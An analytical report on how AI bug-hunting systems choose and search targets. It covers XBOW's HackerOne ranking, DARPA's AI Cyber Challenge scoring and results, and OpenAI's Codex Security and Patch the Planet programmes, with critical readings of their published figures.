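Out of 100 reports with XBOW's mix of outcomes, about 41 are accepted and earn 290 points. The 20 duplicates earn at most 40 points, the three or so that are not applicable lose at most 17, and the rest earn none. The average report therefore adds about three points before any bounty, even though owners accept fewer than half. Sending twice as many reports of the same quality would roughly double the points.

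A high volume of reports can also make up for a lack of serious findings. At 7 points each, 433 accepted reports would earn 3,031 points without a single bounty, more than the 2,850 a specialist would earn for finding 50 severe flaws and receiving the top award for each. XBOW's score can't be calculated this way, because reports to some unpaid programmes earn no reputation and XBOW hasn't said how many of its reports went to them.

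However, researchers can lose points by sending many careless reports. If owners accepted 20 of every 100 reports and marked 40 as not applicable, the sender would lose 60 points. HackerOne also limits how many reports researchers can send once their reputation drops. XBOW's first place is therefore good evidence that it could produce many acceptable reports, but weak evidence that it could find the vulnerabilities that the best human hunters find.

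HackerOne has two other measures that volume doesn't inflate. HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation* defines Signal as the average reputation per report and Impact as the average per bounty, on a scale from 0 to 50. CyberScoop reported a "reputation score" of about 17 for XBOW, which was probably its Impact. If so, XBOW's average was close to the 15 points given for a bounty somewhat below a programme's average.

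### The dispute over first place

Many critics said that XBOW had done well where there was little competition. Professional hunters tend to avoid unpaid vulnerability disclosure programmes, so easy flaws remain there longer. XBOW says that most of its 303 triaged reports went to such programmes, which supports part of the criticism.

On Hacker News, a technology forum, the user summarity started a thread about the ranking, *XBOW, an autonomous penetration tester, has reached the top spot on HackerOne*. One participant noticed that 22 of XBOW's 24 closed reports to Disney were valid, but only 3 of 43 to AT&T. Another pointed out that Disney pays no bounties and AT&T does. That fits the criticism, but a third participant noted that Disney's programme covers far more websites and AT&T's excludes more kinds of report. Two companies are too few to show which explanation is right. Dolan-Gavitt,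 who posts there as moyix, replied that many reports were rejected because of programmes' individual policies or because other researchers had reported the same flaw.

XBOW's earnings are stronger evidence. According to *be skeptical of milestone announcements by young ai startups* (2026), whose writer is building a company in the same field, XBOW's HackerOne profile showed less than $40,000 in bounties since February 2024. Even if all that money had come from the 433 reports accepted by June 2025, the average would be under $93 a report. This shows that XBOW hadn't out-earned professional bounty hunters, but not that the flaws it found were harmless, because software whose owner pays no bounties can still have a critical flaw.

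Other critics thought the flaws themselves were too simple. Casey Ellis, the founder of the rival platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that tools like XBOW find flaws that are easy to test for and easy for a program to confirm. The 2026 critique repeats a colleague's finding that 90% of XBOW's score came from cross-site scripting. Outsiders can't check that figure because most of XBOW's reports are hidden.

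It is still plausible. Cross-site scripting already made up just over half of XBOW's reported Docker Hub flaws, and its share could easily have grown on live sites, because XBOW can confirm it without a canary. In summarity's thread, Dolan-Gavitt conceded that there was a lot of it, but said this was mainly because it is so common. He added that the reported flaws were all real and many were critical. De Moor also rejected the description of XBOW's findings as surface-level, and promised to publish more complex examples.

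XBOW hasn't published how many findings its staff reviewed to arrive at about 1,000 submissions, so it's unclear how much the human reviewers contributed. A participant in summarity's thread asked for the number. Dolan-Gavitt, answering a related complaint about AI-generated junk, said that every report came with a working attack, but that doesn't show how many findings the staff discarded. De Moor put the false-positive rate at 0–10%, depending on the type of flaw. At 10%, the staff would have discarded about 118 false findings to leave 1,060 good ones, which is a manageable amount of work and a small contribution to the result. However, they could also have dropped findings that were real but uninteresting.

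De Moor agreed with critics about the cost, telling CyberScoop that XBOW had so far earned less in bounties than it spent running the system, although he expected computing to get cheaper. Besides earning bounties, the company used HackerOne to test each new feature and kept records of the agents' work to improve its models. Every time an owner accepted or rejected a report, XBOW got an expert's verdict that it would otherwise have had to pay for.

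Some hunters also objected that XBOW, a company with staff and venture funding, was competing against individuals. In *What We've Learned from 5 Months of Hackbot Activity*, HackerOne co-founder Michiel Prins wrote that the platform first admitted AI "hackbots" in February 2025, under special rules. He promised to separate individuals from companies in the rankings. HackerOne soon did so, and its *Hacking in the Age of AI* announced that individual researchers would be listed apart from "AI-powered collectives". Prins told CyberScoop that AI alone wasn't the reason for the change, since plenty of individual hackers use it too.

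### After first place

XBOW took first place worldwide for the second quarter of 2025. Nico Waisman, the company's head of security, then announced in *XBOW on HackerOne* (2025) that XBOW would stop trying to climb the ranking. It would concentrate on testing customers' software before release and keep using HackerOne to try out experimental features. For the paid work, XBOW no longer needed to score hundreds of thousands of sites, because the customer names the target.

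By May 2026, XBOW was selling continuous testing to large companies and had joined an Amazon programme that helps it reach more of them. It also kept finding flaws in other companies' products. Waisman (2026) reported in *Three Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in Microsoft Software Identified Autonomously by XBOW* that Microsoft's March security update credited XBOW with finding a critical flaw in a Microsoft pricing service. This credit was separate from HackerOne's ranking.

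The 2026 critique says XBOW was still submitting reports to HackerOne, but mostly the same freelancers as before had returned to the top of the bounty platforms' rankings. Its writer takes this as a sign that AI hadn't displaced human hunters. HackerOne's ranking is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the platform had by then moved companies to a separate ranking.

Other AI companies soon claimed high places. HACKBOX claimed first place in a monthly ranking in late 2025, but its press release, *HackerOne Releases Q4 Rankings* (2026), doesn't give the number of flaws its product found. FireCompass' *AI Pentest Agent Reaches HackerOne's Top 3 on a $5,000-a-Month Budget* (2026) reports that the company's agents came third among businesses in the US ranking after sending 150 reports between April and June. Owners accepted 19 of them, and 58 were duplicates. At $5,000 a month, each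 accepted report cost about $790. Third place with 19 accepted reports suggests that the business ranking had become much easier to climb than the one XBOW topped, although a few large bounties could have added many points.

Shinobi (2026), which makes another automated tester, reached the top of the business ranking in August with a very different mix of flaws. Of its 161 listed findings, 62 let one user reach another's data and only six were cross-site scripting. The company says owners accepted over 80% of its reports and that the rest were duplicates. That record depended heavily on people, who set the scope for each target, entered the programme's restrictions, checked every finding by hand and submitted mostly the serious ones. Still, the list is evidence that an AI system can top the ranking without relying only on simple flaws.

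Reports to HackerOne rose 22% between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Ng (2026), in *AI is driving a flood of crypto bug reports*, and the platform began using AI agents to close obvious spam and duplicates. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, expects routine medium-severity flaws to earn less as they become easier to find. But payments to researchers grew 26% in the first half of the year, she said in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026). If payments for those flaws do fall, a selection score like XBOW's would have to favour different targets to give the same return.

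Two individual bounty hunters, Thacker and JD, one of them a full-time cardiologist, have also built such a system. In the first half of 2026 they found 126 flaws through HackerOne, Google's bounty programme and direct reports to companies. In *we built a hackbot*, Thacker and JD (2026) say that since December 2025 a skilled hacker has been able to spend hundreds of dollars on a model and earn thousands in bounties. Thacker had earlier predicted that hackbots would spread once they earned more than they cost, which XBOW's hadn't done in 2025. The pair don't publish full accounts, but they rate 70% of their findings high or critical, compared with a third for XBOW.

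They count 112 of the 126 reports as confirmed, which is generous because that number includes reports still under review. They describe a system that searches for vulnerabilities without supervision, yet about 80% of its early findings were false. Adding a second model to try to disprove the findings lowered the false share only to about 60%. Unless the system later improved greatly, the two men must have removed many false findings themselves.

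Their system did, however, let a model take part in target selection by deciding how much effort to spend on each site. The two men supplied a list of bounty targets, and at first the agent stopped working on each after about twenty minutes. When they made it persist, it spent hours on sites with almost nothing to attack. They then added a second agent that watched the first, judged how promising the site looked, and could direct the first agent to continue or move on to the next target.

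## What was left for the machines to choose in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge?

In the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, seven teams submitted finished cyber reasoning systems, and the rules prohibited any human interaction after that, according to Trail of Bits (2025), the New York security company that came second. The teams couldn't watch their systems and change the instructions when they wasted time, as Thacker and JD could. The scored round lasted about 143 hours, or nearly six days. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's technical report, dates the round to 26 June 2025, and DARPA announced the results on 8 August at the DEF CON hacking conference.

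During those six days, nobody could restart a crashed machine or point a system at a more promising file, but the organisers had already made most of the decisions about targets.

### What the organisers settled in advance

The organisers chose the software. According to Zhang and colleagues, the 48 scored challenges came from 24 projects in OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service. The organisers wanted software that matters to critical infrastructure or healthcare, and they added any project they wanted that wasn't already in OSS-Fuzz. The projects included curl, which transfers data over the internet, and dcm4che, which handles medical images. They ranged in size from 16,000 lines of code to 4.9 million for the network analyser Wireshark.

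The organisers also supplied all 301 harnesses. Some projects had one and another had 55. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a proof of vulnerability, an input that reproducibly triggers the flaw through a harness. Systems could therefore prove only the flaws that a harness could reach. Five further challenges had no harness, and the organisers did not score them. Zhang and colleagues list harness writing among the requirements for "full autonomy" in a future contest.

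The organisers also planted most of the 63 flaws. They wrote these by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities rather than reusing real ones, which a language model might have recalled from its training data. Some planted flaws were rather artificial. At least three were backdoors labelled with a "flag" string, as in hacking competitions, and deleting the marked code fixed them.

The tasks were 16 full scans, in which the system had 12 hours to search a whole project, and 32 delta scans, in which it had six hours to look for flaws that a particular change had introduced. The changes in which the organisers had planted a flaw were between 163 and 1,407 lines long. In most of the delta scans, then, people had chosen the program and had also narrowed the search to a few pages of code.

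They also sent the systems 13 warnings from static analysers, which look for suspicious code without running it. The systems had to determine which warnings were correct; eight were and five were not.

The teams knew the pool of projects but not which ones they would get. Five teams collected test inputs from public sources beforehand so their fuzzers wouldn't have to start without any.

### What the systems could decide

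A system could have up to eight challenges at once, according to *ATLANTIS*. It had to divide its computing between them, then between the harnesses in each project, and between methods such as fuzzing and having a model read the code. Each team had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of model credits. According to Theori (2025), the company that came third, the amount spent didn't affect the score.

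Much of this division followed rules the teams had written in advance. Team Atlanta, the eventual winner, gave its system 30 minutes to fix each flaw. Building Wireshark used up most of that time, and the system missed at least one fix that one of its agents could make when run alone. Theori set a spending cap for each task and rented a fixed number of machines. The models had more freedom over the details, such as which suspected flaw to pursue and what input to try next.

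The teams also used very different amounts of their budgets. Team Atlanta's system spent $103,300, while Lacrosse's, which came last, spent $7,800. Five of the seven used less than a quarter of their model credits. The low spending was partly by design, since a system built around fuzzing needs little from a model, and partly due to breakdowns.

### How the scoring steered the search

A proof of vulnerability earned up to two points and a patch up to six. A correct verdict on a static analyser's warning earned up to one. The value of each fell steadily until the deadline, when it was worth half:

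points = maximum × (0.5 + time left / (2 × time allowed))

If a system doing a 12-hour full scan submits a proof after three hours and a patch after six, the proof earns 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) = 1.75 points and the patch earns 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) = 4.5. The system can also submit a "bundle" to claim that the proof and the patch concern the same flaw. A correct bundle earns half of their combined value, or 3.125 points, for a total of 9.375, but the system loses points if the claim is wrong.

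The organisers then multiplied the total for each challenge by an accuracy factor:

accuracy factor = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the share of the system's counted submissions that were accurate. Because of the fourth power, the penalty is very small when accuracy is high. A system with 90% accuracy keeps 99.99% of its points. At 50% it keeps 93.75%, which would reduce the total above to 8.79, and at 40% it keeps 87%.

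Under these rules, one patch was worth three proofs, so a system with a known flaw and an hour to spare usually did better to fix that flaw than to look for another. Duplicate proofs didn't count against accuracy, and all seven teams had their systems submit each new proof immediately. Redundant patches did count against it, so most teams were more careful about submitting them.

### Three ways to build a system

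Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), published before the results, described the finalists as divided over whether AI should replace or supplement traditional tools and how much to risk on uncertain submissions. The top three teams took quite different approaches to these questions.

Team Atlanta, from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, mostly avoided choosing between methods by running many of them. Its system, Atlantis, was a group of systems that shared as little as possible, so that one could fail without stopping the others. One searched C code, one searched Java, and a third, Atlantis-Multilang, worked on either. The C system made heavy changes to a program as it compiled it, which let the fuzzer steer towards chosen code but could break the build. Atlantis-Multilang did not modify the build and relied more on language models. Team Atlanta also had these two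 systems divide their resources differently, one by time and the other by space, which presumably means taking turns on the same machines versus working on separate ones.

To stop Atlantis from "fixing" the harnesses, the team had included a line of code that made it skip any file with "fuzz" in its path. Hours before the deadline, a test showed that the organisers were putting "ossfuzz" in project names, so Atlantis might have skipped every file in a project. The team corrected the line, and later found that none of the scored projects had such a name.

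Trail of Bits gave its models the least freedom of the three. Its engineers broke the work of their system, Buttercup, into fixed steps and used a model only where ordinary tools fell short. They avoided the most expensive reasoning models because they expected a mid-priced model to be adequate if the steps were small enough.

Theori's system, RoboDuck, did the opposite, using models for every part of the job and keeping fuzzing as a backup. It built a list of possible flaws, some of them from Infer, a conventional analyser that was wrong about 99.9% of the time by Theori's standards. A cheap model scored the flaws, and an agent took a closer look at the most promising. Three models then tried in parallel to write an input that would trigger each surviving flaw. When one succeeded, the system stopped the other two.

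Theori's system, RoboDuck, started working on a patch and a proof of the bug at the same time, and if it had no proof after 45 minutes, it could submit the patch anyway. Team Atlanta's system could do this too, but the team debated the risk and switched the feature off. Team Atlanta credits Theori with three correct patches made this way, without anyone first making the program fail. But RoboDuck also submitted many bad patches, mostly in bursts on a few challenges, and lost 16.3 points for them. Without any penalties, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits and won the $3 million second prize instead of the $1.5 million third prize.

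The counts in this table are Zhang and colleagues' submission totals multiplied by their accuracy rates. Each accepted proof is for a different flaw.

| Team | Proofs accepted | Patches accepted | Spending | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 of 37 | $103,300 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 of 24 | $39,600 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 of 63 | $31,800 | 210.7 |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 28 | 14 of 60 | $75,400 | 153.7 |
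| Shellphish | 28 | 11 of 11 | $57,800 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 of 4 | $39,800 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 of 3 | $7,800 | 9.6 |

Team 42-b3yond-6ug placed sixth, although it found almost as many flaws as the winner and was second only to it in accepted proofs. Its system relied on traditional fuzzing and used models only for supporting jobs such as writing starting inputs. The team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in the code that submitted its patches.

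### Why the same results give two sets of percentages

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest for DARPA, gave these as 77% and 61% at DEF CON, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. DARPA's written announcement, *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), now gives 86% and 68%. The percentages differ because the two sources use different totals for the number of planted flaws.

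| | Share of 70 | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 54 found | 77% | 86% |
| 43 patched | 61% | 68% |

According to a note at the end of the announcement, it originally gave 70 flaws, and the contest's administrator reduced this to 63 "upon further review". The note doesn't give the review's findings. The most likely explanation is that the other seven flaws were in the five unscored challenges, which had no harnesses. Carney's 70 flaws belonged to 53 challenges, whereas the 63 that Zhang and colleagues count belonged to the 48 scored ones. No system could have proved flaws in the unscored challenges, so it would make sense to leave them out. The old figure still circulates, for example in a DARPA podcast.

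The corrected announcement also wrongly says that teams patched 68% "of the vulnerabilities identified". They patched 43 of the 54 identified, which is 80%. The 68% is the share of all the planted flaws, including those that nobody found.

Carney's slides define DARPA's figure of about $152 as the cost of one success of any kind, whether a proof, a patch, a bundle or a verdict on a warning. Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON* misread it as the price "per fix". The teams spent $359,000 on computing and models, which at $152 each implies about 2,360 successes. Zhang and colleagues record only about 430 accepted submissions, excluding repeats. DARPA therefore probably counted repeats, since Lacrosse's system alone sent more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Without repeats, a success cost about $830 and an accepted patch about $3,600. Those are still low prices for security work, but they leave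 out the two years that engineers spent building the systems.

### How much would plain fuzzing have found?

Fuzzers were finding bugs in these projects long before language models could, so the total of 54 flaws found out of 63 doesn't show how much the new technology contributed. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested parallel fuzzing by itself, in which several fuzzers run at once and share any input that reaches new code. Under ideal conditions, it found 34 of the 63 flaws.

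That makes the contest's main result look less impressive, though the organisers partly intended it. According to their documents, some projects, including the censorship-avoidance tool shadowsocks, contained mostly flaws that a fuzzer could find, because those challenges were meant to test patching and the sorting of duplicates.

The competing systems found 22 flaws that parallel fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues mainly credit the language models. A fuzzer makes mostly random changes to its inputs, so it has almost no chance of producing a valid PDF with a form inside it, or a file path that becomes dangerous only after the program decodes it. A language model can read the code that checks the input and write input that passes. The best evidence is that the fourth-placed team's system, which had only basic fuzzing and a set of strategies built on language models, found several of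 the 22.

The systems found 22 flaws that plain fuzzing couldn't. Fifteen were in delta scans, where the organisers had shown the systems which lines to examine, and seven were in full scans. Part of the reason for the difference is that the full scans had fewer flaws of this kind (at most 12, compared with at least 17 in the delta scans). Even so, the models did better when people had narrowed the search.

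No method worked on some of the flaws. Two in curl required the attacker's input to go through calculations such as AES encryption, which the models kept getting wrong. In PDFBox, a Java library for PDF files, a shallow bug kept making the program hang before the search could reach the deeper ones.

Zhang and colleagues are more doubtful about patches. They gave the flaws to two coding agents outside the contest and had experts read every patch that passed the automatic checks. The experts rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. One common mistake was to stop the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by ending an infinite loop after a fixed number of rounds. The contest systems also made such mistakes, though mostly less often. A proof of vulnerability that stops working is only weak evidence that a patch has fixed the flaw properly.

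### Why several systems stopped working

Team Atlanta scored 79% more than Trail of Bits, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score gaps to reliability. The organisers released the challenges in seven batches. Trail of Bits and Theori kept up with the leader at first, then almost stopped scoring after the third and fourth batches. This was probably because of Wireshark, whose 47 harnesses came to 20.9 gigabytes once compiled. The compiled files as a whole needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori's system also seems to have still been working on challenges from the first batch when the third arrived. These are the most likely explanations, but they are not certain because the teams sent the organisers only some of their records.

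Lacrosse's failure is clearer. The machine that assigned all the work ran out of memory early on and never recovered. Atlantis, the winner, did nothing on any of the challenges from Apache POI, a Java library for Office documents, but kept reporting that it was running.

Normally, an engineer would have noticed a full disk and cleared it, but the competition banned human contact, so small faults like this led to days of lost work. The ranking therefore reflects how well a system could run unattended at least as much as how well it could search. Luck also affected the ranking, since the organisers had no particular reason for the order of the challenges. If the full scan of Wireshark had come in the last batch, Trail of Bits and Theori might have kept scoring for much longer.

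### The flaws that nobody planted

The systems also found real vulnerabilities, but published counts differ. DARPA announced 18, 12 in Java projects and six in C, with patches for 11. The maintainers of systemd had meanwhile found and fixed one of the 18 themselves. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12. Woeste of OSTIF, an organisation that arranges security reviews of open-source software, gives 27 in *Hack to the Future*. OSTIF had the security firm Ada Logics test each finding before telling any maintainer, and the firm reproduced all 27.

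Not all of the 27 were vulnerabilities. Apache POI's maintainers warn users to expect any type of exception when the library processes a document, so they don't treat such exceptions as security problems. Code changes since the contest had removed other bugs, and OSS-Fuzz had already reported one that remained unfixed. Woeste suggests that future systems should read a project's documentation and check which kinds of bug its maintainers accept before reporting anything. Most of the real Java flaws that Zhang and colleagues list made a program run out of memory or overflow its stack, which can crash a service but doesn't usually let an attacker take it over.

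Some challenges contained no planted flaws and were used only to hunt for real ones, which makes them the part of the contest closest to ordinary security work. Zhang and colleagues count eight, but their table has seven full scans without a planted flaw, and they mention at least two such delta scans. The changes to search in these delta scans were much larger, from 3,200 lines to more than a million.

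Only two of the 25 real flaws were in challenges where the organisers had planted none. One was in healthcare-data-harmonization, which converts medical records between formats, and the other was in HertzBeat, a monitoring program. The systems found nothing in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, although it had 30 harnesses. The other 23 real flaws, including nine in PDFBox, were in code that also contained planted flaws.

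Nobody knows how many real flaws there were, so finding two might be a poor result or nearly all of them. Four of the seven projects without planted flaws had only one harness, which left most of their code out of reach. A system that finds 86% of planted flaws can't be expected to find 86% of real ones.

### What changed when the teams proposed real targets

When the contest ended, DARPA offered the finalists another $1.4 million. It first described the money as a reward for getting the technology into software used by critical infrastructure. Infosecurity Magazine reported that payment would depend on measurable adoption by infrastructure organisations. In practice, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the teams proposed important software to search. DARPA reviewed the proposals and tracked how the teams dealt with the maintainers.

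When the programme ended in March 2026, the teams' total stood at 83 vulnerabilities. These were spread over more than 30 projects, some commercial and some open-source, among them Linux, Android and two databases, Redis and SQLite. DARPA had awarded $830,000, or 59% of the money.

Cybersecurity Dive reports limits of $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. But the $830,000 total is exactly $10,000 for each of the 83 vulnerabilities, and a per-project limit would allow that total only if DARPA often paid several teams for the same project. The $10,000 limit may therefore have applied to each vulnerability instead. A per-project limit would have encouraged teams to switch projects after finding one flaw, whereas a per-vulnerability limit would have encouraged them to stay with projects that had many.

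Under the programme, the teams' staff chose the targets instead of DARPA's organisers, with DARPA's approval, and the machines still had no part in the choice. The staff favoured widely used software. Theori's system, now a commercial product called Xint, found flaws in the popular databases Postgres and MariaDB and in the core of Apple's operating systems. Team Atlanta's system found flaws in U-Boot, which starts up many small devices.

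Infrastructure operators were harder to reach. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that his company had agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Some thought their own security staff were enough, and others couldn't get permission internally. Trail of Bits did better with medical devices, through a partnership with the US health department. But the devices' built-in software usually comes without source code, so the company had to build a new system to analyse it.

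The other systems also needed changes. In the contest, they had looked for planted flaws and sent their output to a scoring program. Now they had to find accidental flaws, accept a wider range of inputs and write reports that a busy maintainer could follow.

The results also became harder to judge, because there was no known total to measure them against, but maintainers' responses can be counted. The fourth-placed team, which built FuzzingBrain, reports 62 vulnerabilities in 26 open-source projects since the contest. Maintainers have confirmed 43 of them, or 69%, and patched 36. Woeste reports that Team Atlanta found 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects, of which maintainers had fixed nine and confirmed another eight, and that the sixth-placed team found 12 in and around the Linux kernel and ten in other programs.

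These three totals add up to 109, more than the bonus programme's 83 for all seven teams, so they must include work outside it. They may also overlap, because both FuzzingBrain and the sixth-placed team searched OpenLDAP, which manages directories of users, and Mosquitto, which passes messages between connected devices. In the contest, seven systems searched the same code because the organisers wanted to compare them. With real software, a second search of the same project may mostly repeat the first one's findings, while a less famous program isn't searched.

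## Who decides which code OpenAI's and Google's agents examine?

Customers supply the code that OpenAI's main bug-hunting product examines, so it doesn't need a ranking like XBOW's. OpenAI launched the product for a small group of testers in October 2025 as Aardvark, which *Introducing Aardvark* describes as "an autonomous agent". In March 2026, OpenAI renamed it Codex Security, after its coding agent Codex, and began opening it to paying ChatGPT customers.

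OpenAI and Google have also searched a lot of open-source software on their own initiative. Their staff and partners choose most of those targets, and neither company has published a general method for choosing them.

### From a connected repository to a proposed fix

Codex Security works on repositories, which hold a project's code and a record of every change, called a commit. A customer first connects a repository from the code-hosting site GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Codex Security setup*, the customer also picks a branch (one of several parallel versions of the code), an environment for running the program, and a "history window", which sets how far back to scan. A longer window gives the agent more context but takes more time. The customer therefore chooses the target and partly determines how much effort the agent puts into it.

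The agent then reads the whole repository and drafts a threat model. XBOW used threat models to decide which programs to attack, but this one covers a program the customer has already chosen. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* gives a short sample for a service that changes people's account details. The sample lists the outside input the service accepts, such as uploaded files, and the internal systems it relies on. It ends with the areas to review first, including the checks on users' identity.

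Customers can edit this draft, and their edits steer later scans. If a customer never edits it, the model decides where the search focuses, and mistakes in the draft could hide flaws. For instance, if the draft wrongly described an internal service as inaccessible to outsiders, the agent might give low priority to an attack through that service.

Next, the agent scans the commits in the history window, starting with the newest, and later scans new ones as developers add them. It compares each change with the rest of the repository, because a change can look harmless by itself. A developer might delete a length check that seems redundant without noticing that a distant part of the program depended on it. The job resembles the delta scans in DARPA's contest, except that nobody has planted a flaw. The scan order is fixed, so the model doesn't decide which commits to examine. The agent may miss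 a flaw older than the window unless a later change leads it back to that flaw. An update in June 2026 let customers scan an entire codebase, part of one, or a single change.

When the agent finds a possible flaw, it tries to trigger it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where an attack can do no damage. OpenAI says the agent does this "where possible", and the check works better if the customer has set up an environment where the program runs properly. Codex then drafts a patch. A person reviews the finding and the patch, and decides whether to create a pull request, a proposal to add the change to the project. OpenAI says in its FAQ that the product doesn't replace manual security review.

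People therefore act at the start and the end, and may correct the threat model in between. Customers can also change the severity of a finding, and the system uses those changes to refine the threat model. A command-line version released in July 2026 can scan repositories in bulk, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI open-sources Codex Security CLI to help developers find and fix vulnerabilities*. That makes it easier to search all of a company's code, which would reduce the need to choose targets.

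### What OpenAI's first figures counted

At the October launch, OpenAI reported that Aardvark had found 92% of the flaws in a set of "golden" repositories, which are test projects containing flaws that were already known or had been planted. The figure doesn't account for false alarms, so an agent that found 92 of 100 flaws would score 92% whether it also reported five false ones or 5,000. OpenAI didn't give the number of repositories or flaws, and the model's training data might have included descriptions of some of the known flaws.

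The first results from real software were ten CVEs in open-source projects. In March 2026, OpenAI published much larger numbers from its testers' repositories. Over 30 days, the agent scanned more than 1.2 million commits and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings. Dividing the findings by 1.2 million gives the following rates, which are slightly too high because the agent scanned more commits than that.

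| Severity | Findings | Per 1,000 commits | Commits per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 792 | 0.66 | 1,515 |
| High | 10,561 | 8.80 | 114 |
| Both | 11,353 | 9.46 | 106 |

OpenAI says critical issues appeared in under 0.1% of commits and takes this as a sign that the agent doesn't overwhelm reviewers with noise. But the rate shows only how rarely the agent labels an issue "critical", not whether the 792 issues it labeled that way were real. It also excludes high-severity findings, which were 13 times as numerous.

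The combined rate of serious security findings, 0.95% of commits, is surprisingly high given that OpenAI said at the launch that about 1.2% of commits introduce bugs. But the two figures may come from very different code, one commit can produce several findings, and some findings may have been false alarms. OpenAI says false positives fell by more than half during the test period but gives no starting rate, so the share could have dropped from 80% to under 40% or from 10% to under 5%.

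### Why the CVEs came from different code

OpenAI's March announcement also mentioned fourteen CVEs from a separate project, in which OpenAI scanned the open-source repositories "we rely on most" and reported serious flaws to their maintainers. The Hacker News conflated the two projects' results, writing that the 11,353 findings included vulnerabilities in OpenSSH, PHP and other open-source programs.

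The identifiers suggest otherwise. OpenAI's appendix lists 16, perhaps because someone else had also reported two of the flaws. Thirteen contain the year 2025, so OpenAI probably knew about most of the flaws before the 30 days began in February 2026. A few projects could still appear in both sets, because OpenAI had invited open-source projects to join the test.

Dividing fourteen CVEs by 11,353 findings would therefore not measure how often the agent was right. Many of the flaws the testers found would never get a CVE anyway. If a company fixes a flaw in its own private website, nobody else has a copy to update, so there is usually no reason to add the flaw to a public catalogue.

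OpenAI hasn't said how it measured which projects it relied on most, how many it scanned, or in how many it found nothing. Seven of the 16 identifiers in the appendix belong to Thorium, a platform for analysing malware, and two to Gogs, which people use to host code on their own servers. OpenAI may use both, but neither is an obvious foundation of an AI company's products, which makes the description harder to interpret. A single choice of target can also greatly affect the total, since the list would have had nine identifiers without Thorium.

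### What Codex Security has reported since

In April 2026, OpenAI said Codex Security had contributed to fixes for more than 3,000 critical and high-severity vulnerabilities. By then, it had also offered free scanning to over 1,000 open-source projects through a programme that lets them use the agent on their own code. The maintainers of vLLM, a program for running language models, have done so.

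OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), published in June, gives totals since March of over 30 million commits and more than 30,000 codebases. Human reviewers had marked more than 70,000 findings as fixed, about two per codebase, and the system had automatically judged over 500,000 to be fixed, about 17 per codebase.

The 70,000 figure is better evidence because a person had at least looked at each of those findings. OpenAI doesn't explain how the automatic test works. If the system marks a finding as fixed when a new scan no longer reports it, a false alarm could count as a repair just because the surrounding code changed. Neither number can be compared with April's 3,000, which covered only the two highest severity levels.

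### Open-source projects chosen by application and invitation

In June 2026, OpenAI and Trail of Bits, the runner-up in DARPA's contest, started Patch the Planet, which gives open-source projects help from security engineers and OpenAI's models. Maintainers can apply, and Trail of Bits gives those it selects a week of an engineer's time. The firm also approached maintainers itself. HackerOne, another partner, says in *Patch the Planet* that the programme identifies "a focused set of critical open-source projects" together with maintainers and security firms. None of the partners has published a score or threshold for "critical", so outsiders can't tell why one applicant gets in before another.

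According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), the engineers begin each job by asking the maintainers what help they need. The engineers set the model's objectives and check every security finding by hand before it reaches a maintainer.

Engineers also used old flaws to direct the search. One pipeline takes past CVEs, extracts the pattern behind each, and looks for the same mistake elsewhere in the projects. Models then discard duplicates and likely false alarms and pass the best candidates to an engineer. The method suits models because a known flaw gives them something specific to look for, but it steers the search towards types of mistake people have already catalogued.

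In the first week, the engineers worked on 19 projects, including the Go programming language and the data-transfer tool curl. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counts 51 public issues and 64 pull requests, 37 of them already merged. Some of the pull requests added tests or features rather than fixing vulnerabilities. The count excludes many security reports that went through private channels.

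OpenAI's undated page *Daybreak* and Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) show how the programme had grown at two later points.

| | Earlier, undated | 25 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 41 | 68 |
| Findings | 858 | 1,995 |
| Patches written | 263 | 679 |
| Patches accepted | 143 | 466 |
| Accepted patches as a share of findings | 17% | 23% |

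Exame warns that a finding on this list isn't necessarily a confirmed critical flaw. Accepted patches can also break things that used to work. Exame reports that Trail of Bits examined more than 130 merged changes and found 21 such regressions, or about one for every six changes. Most affected how a program functioned, and the firm judged that none weakened a security protection.

### OpenAI's own choices, from Firefox to Linux

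OpenAI's researchers have also run their own searches of browsers and operating systems. By June 2026 they had confirmed 34 vulnerabilities in the operating system FreeBSD and found more than ten exploitable flaws in Apple's Safari after about a week of concentrated work. The company describes such targets as widely used, but so are hundreds of other programs, and it doesn't explain why it started with these.

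GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox while OpenAI's staff were testing how dangerous the model might be. Mozilla, which makes the browser, fixed the flaw two days before the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew. OpenAI attributes the withdrawals to the fix. If so, several human teams had probably been relying on the same flaw.

Two companies also found the same critical flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. The security firm Calif found it with an OpenAI model as part of Patch the Planet. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* update of October 2026 says that Wiz had found it independently. The overlap suggests that attackers could have found it as well.

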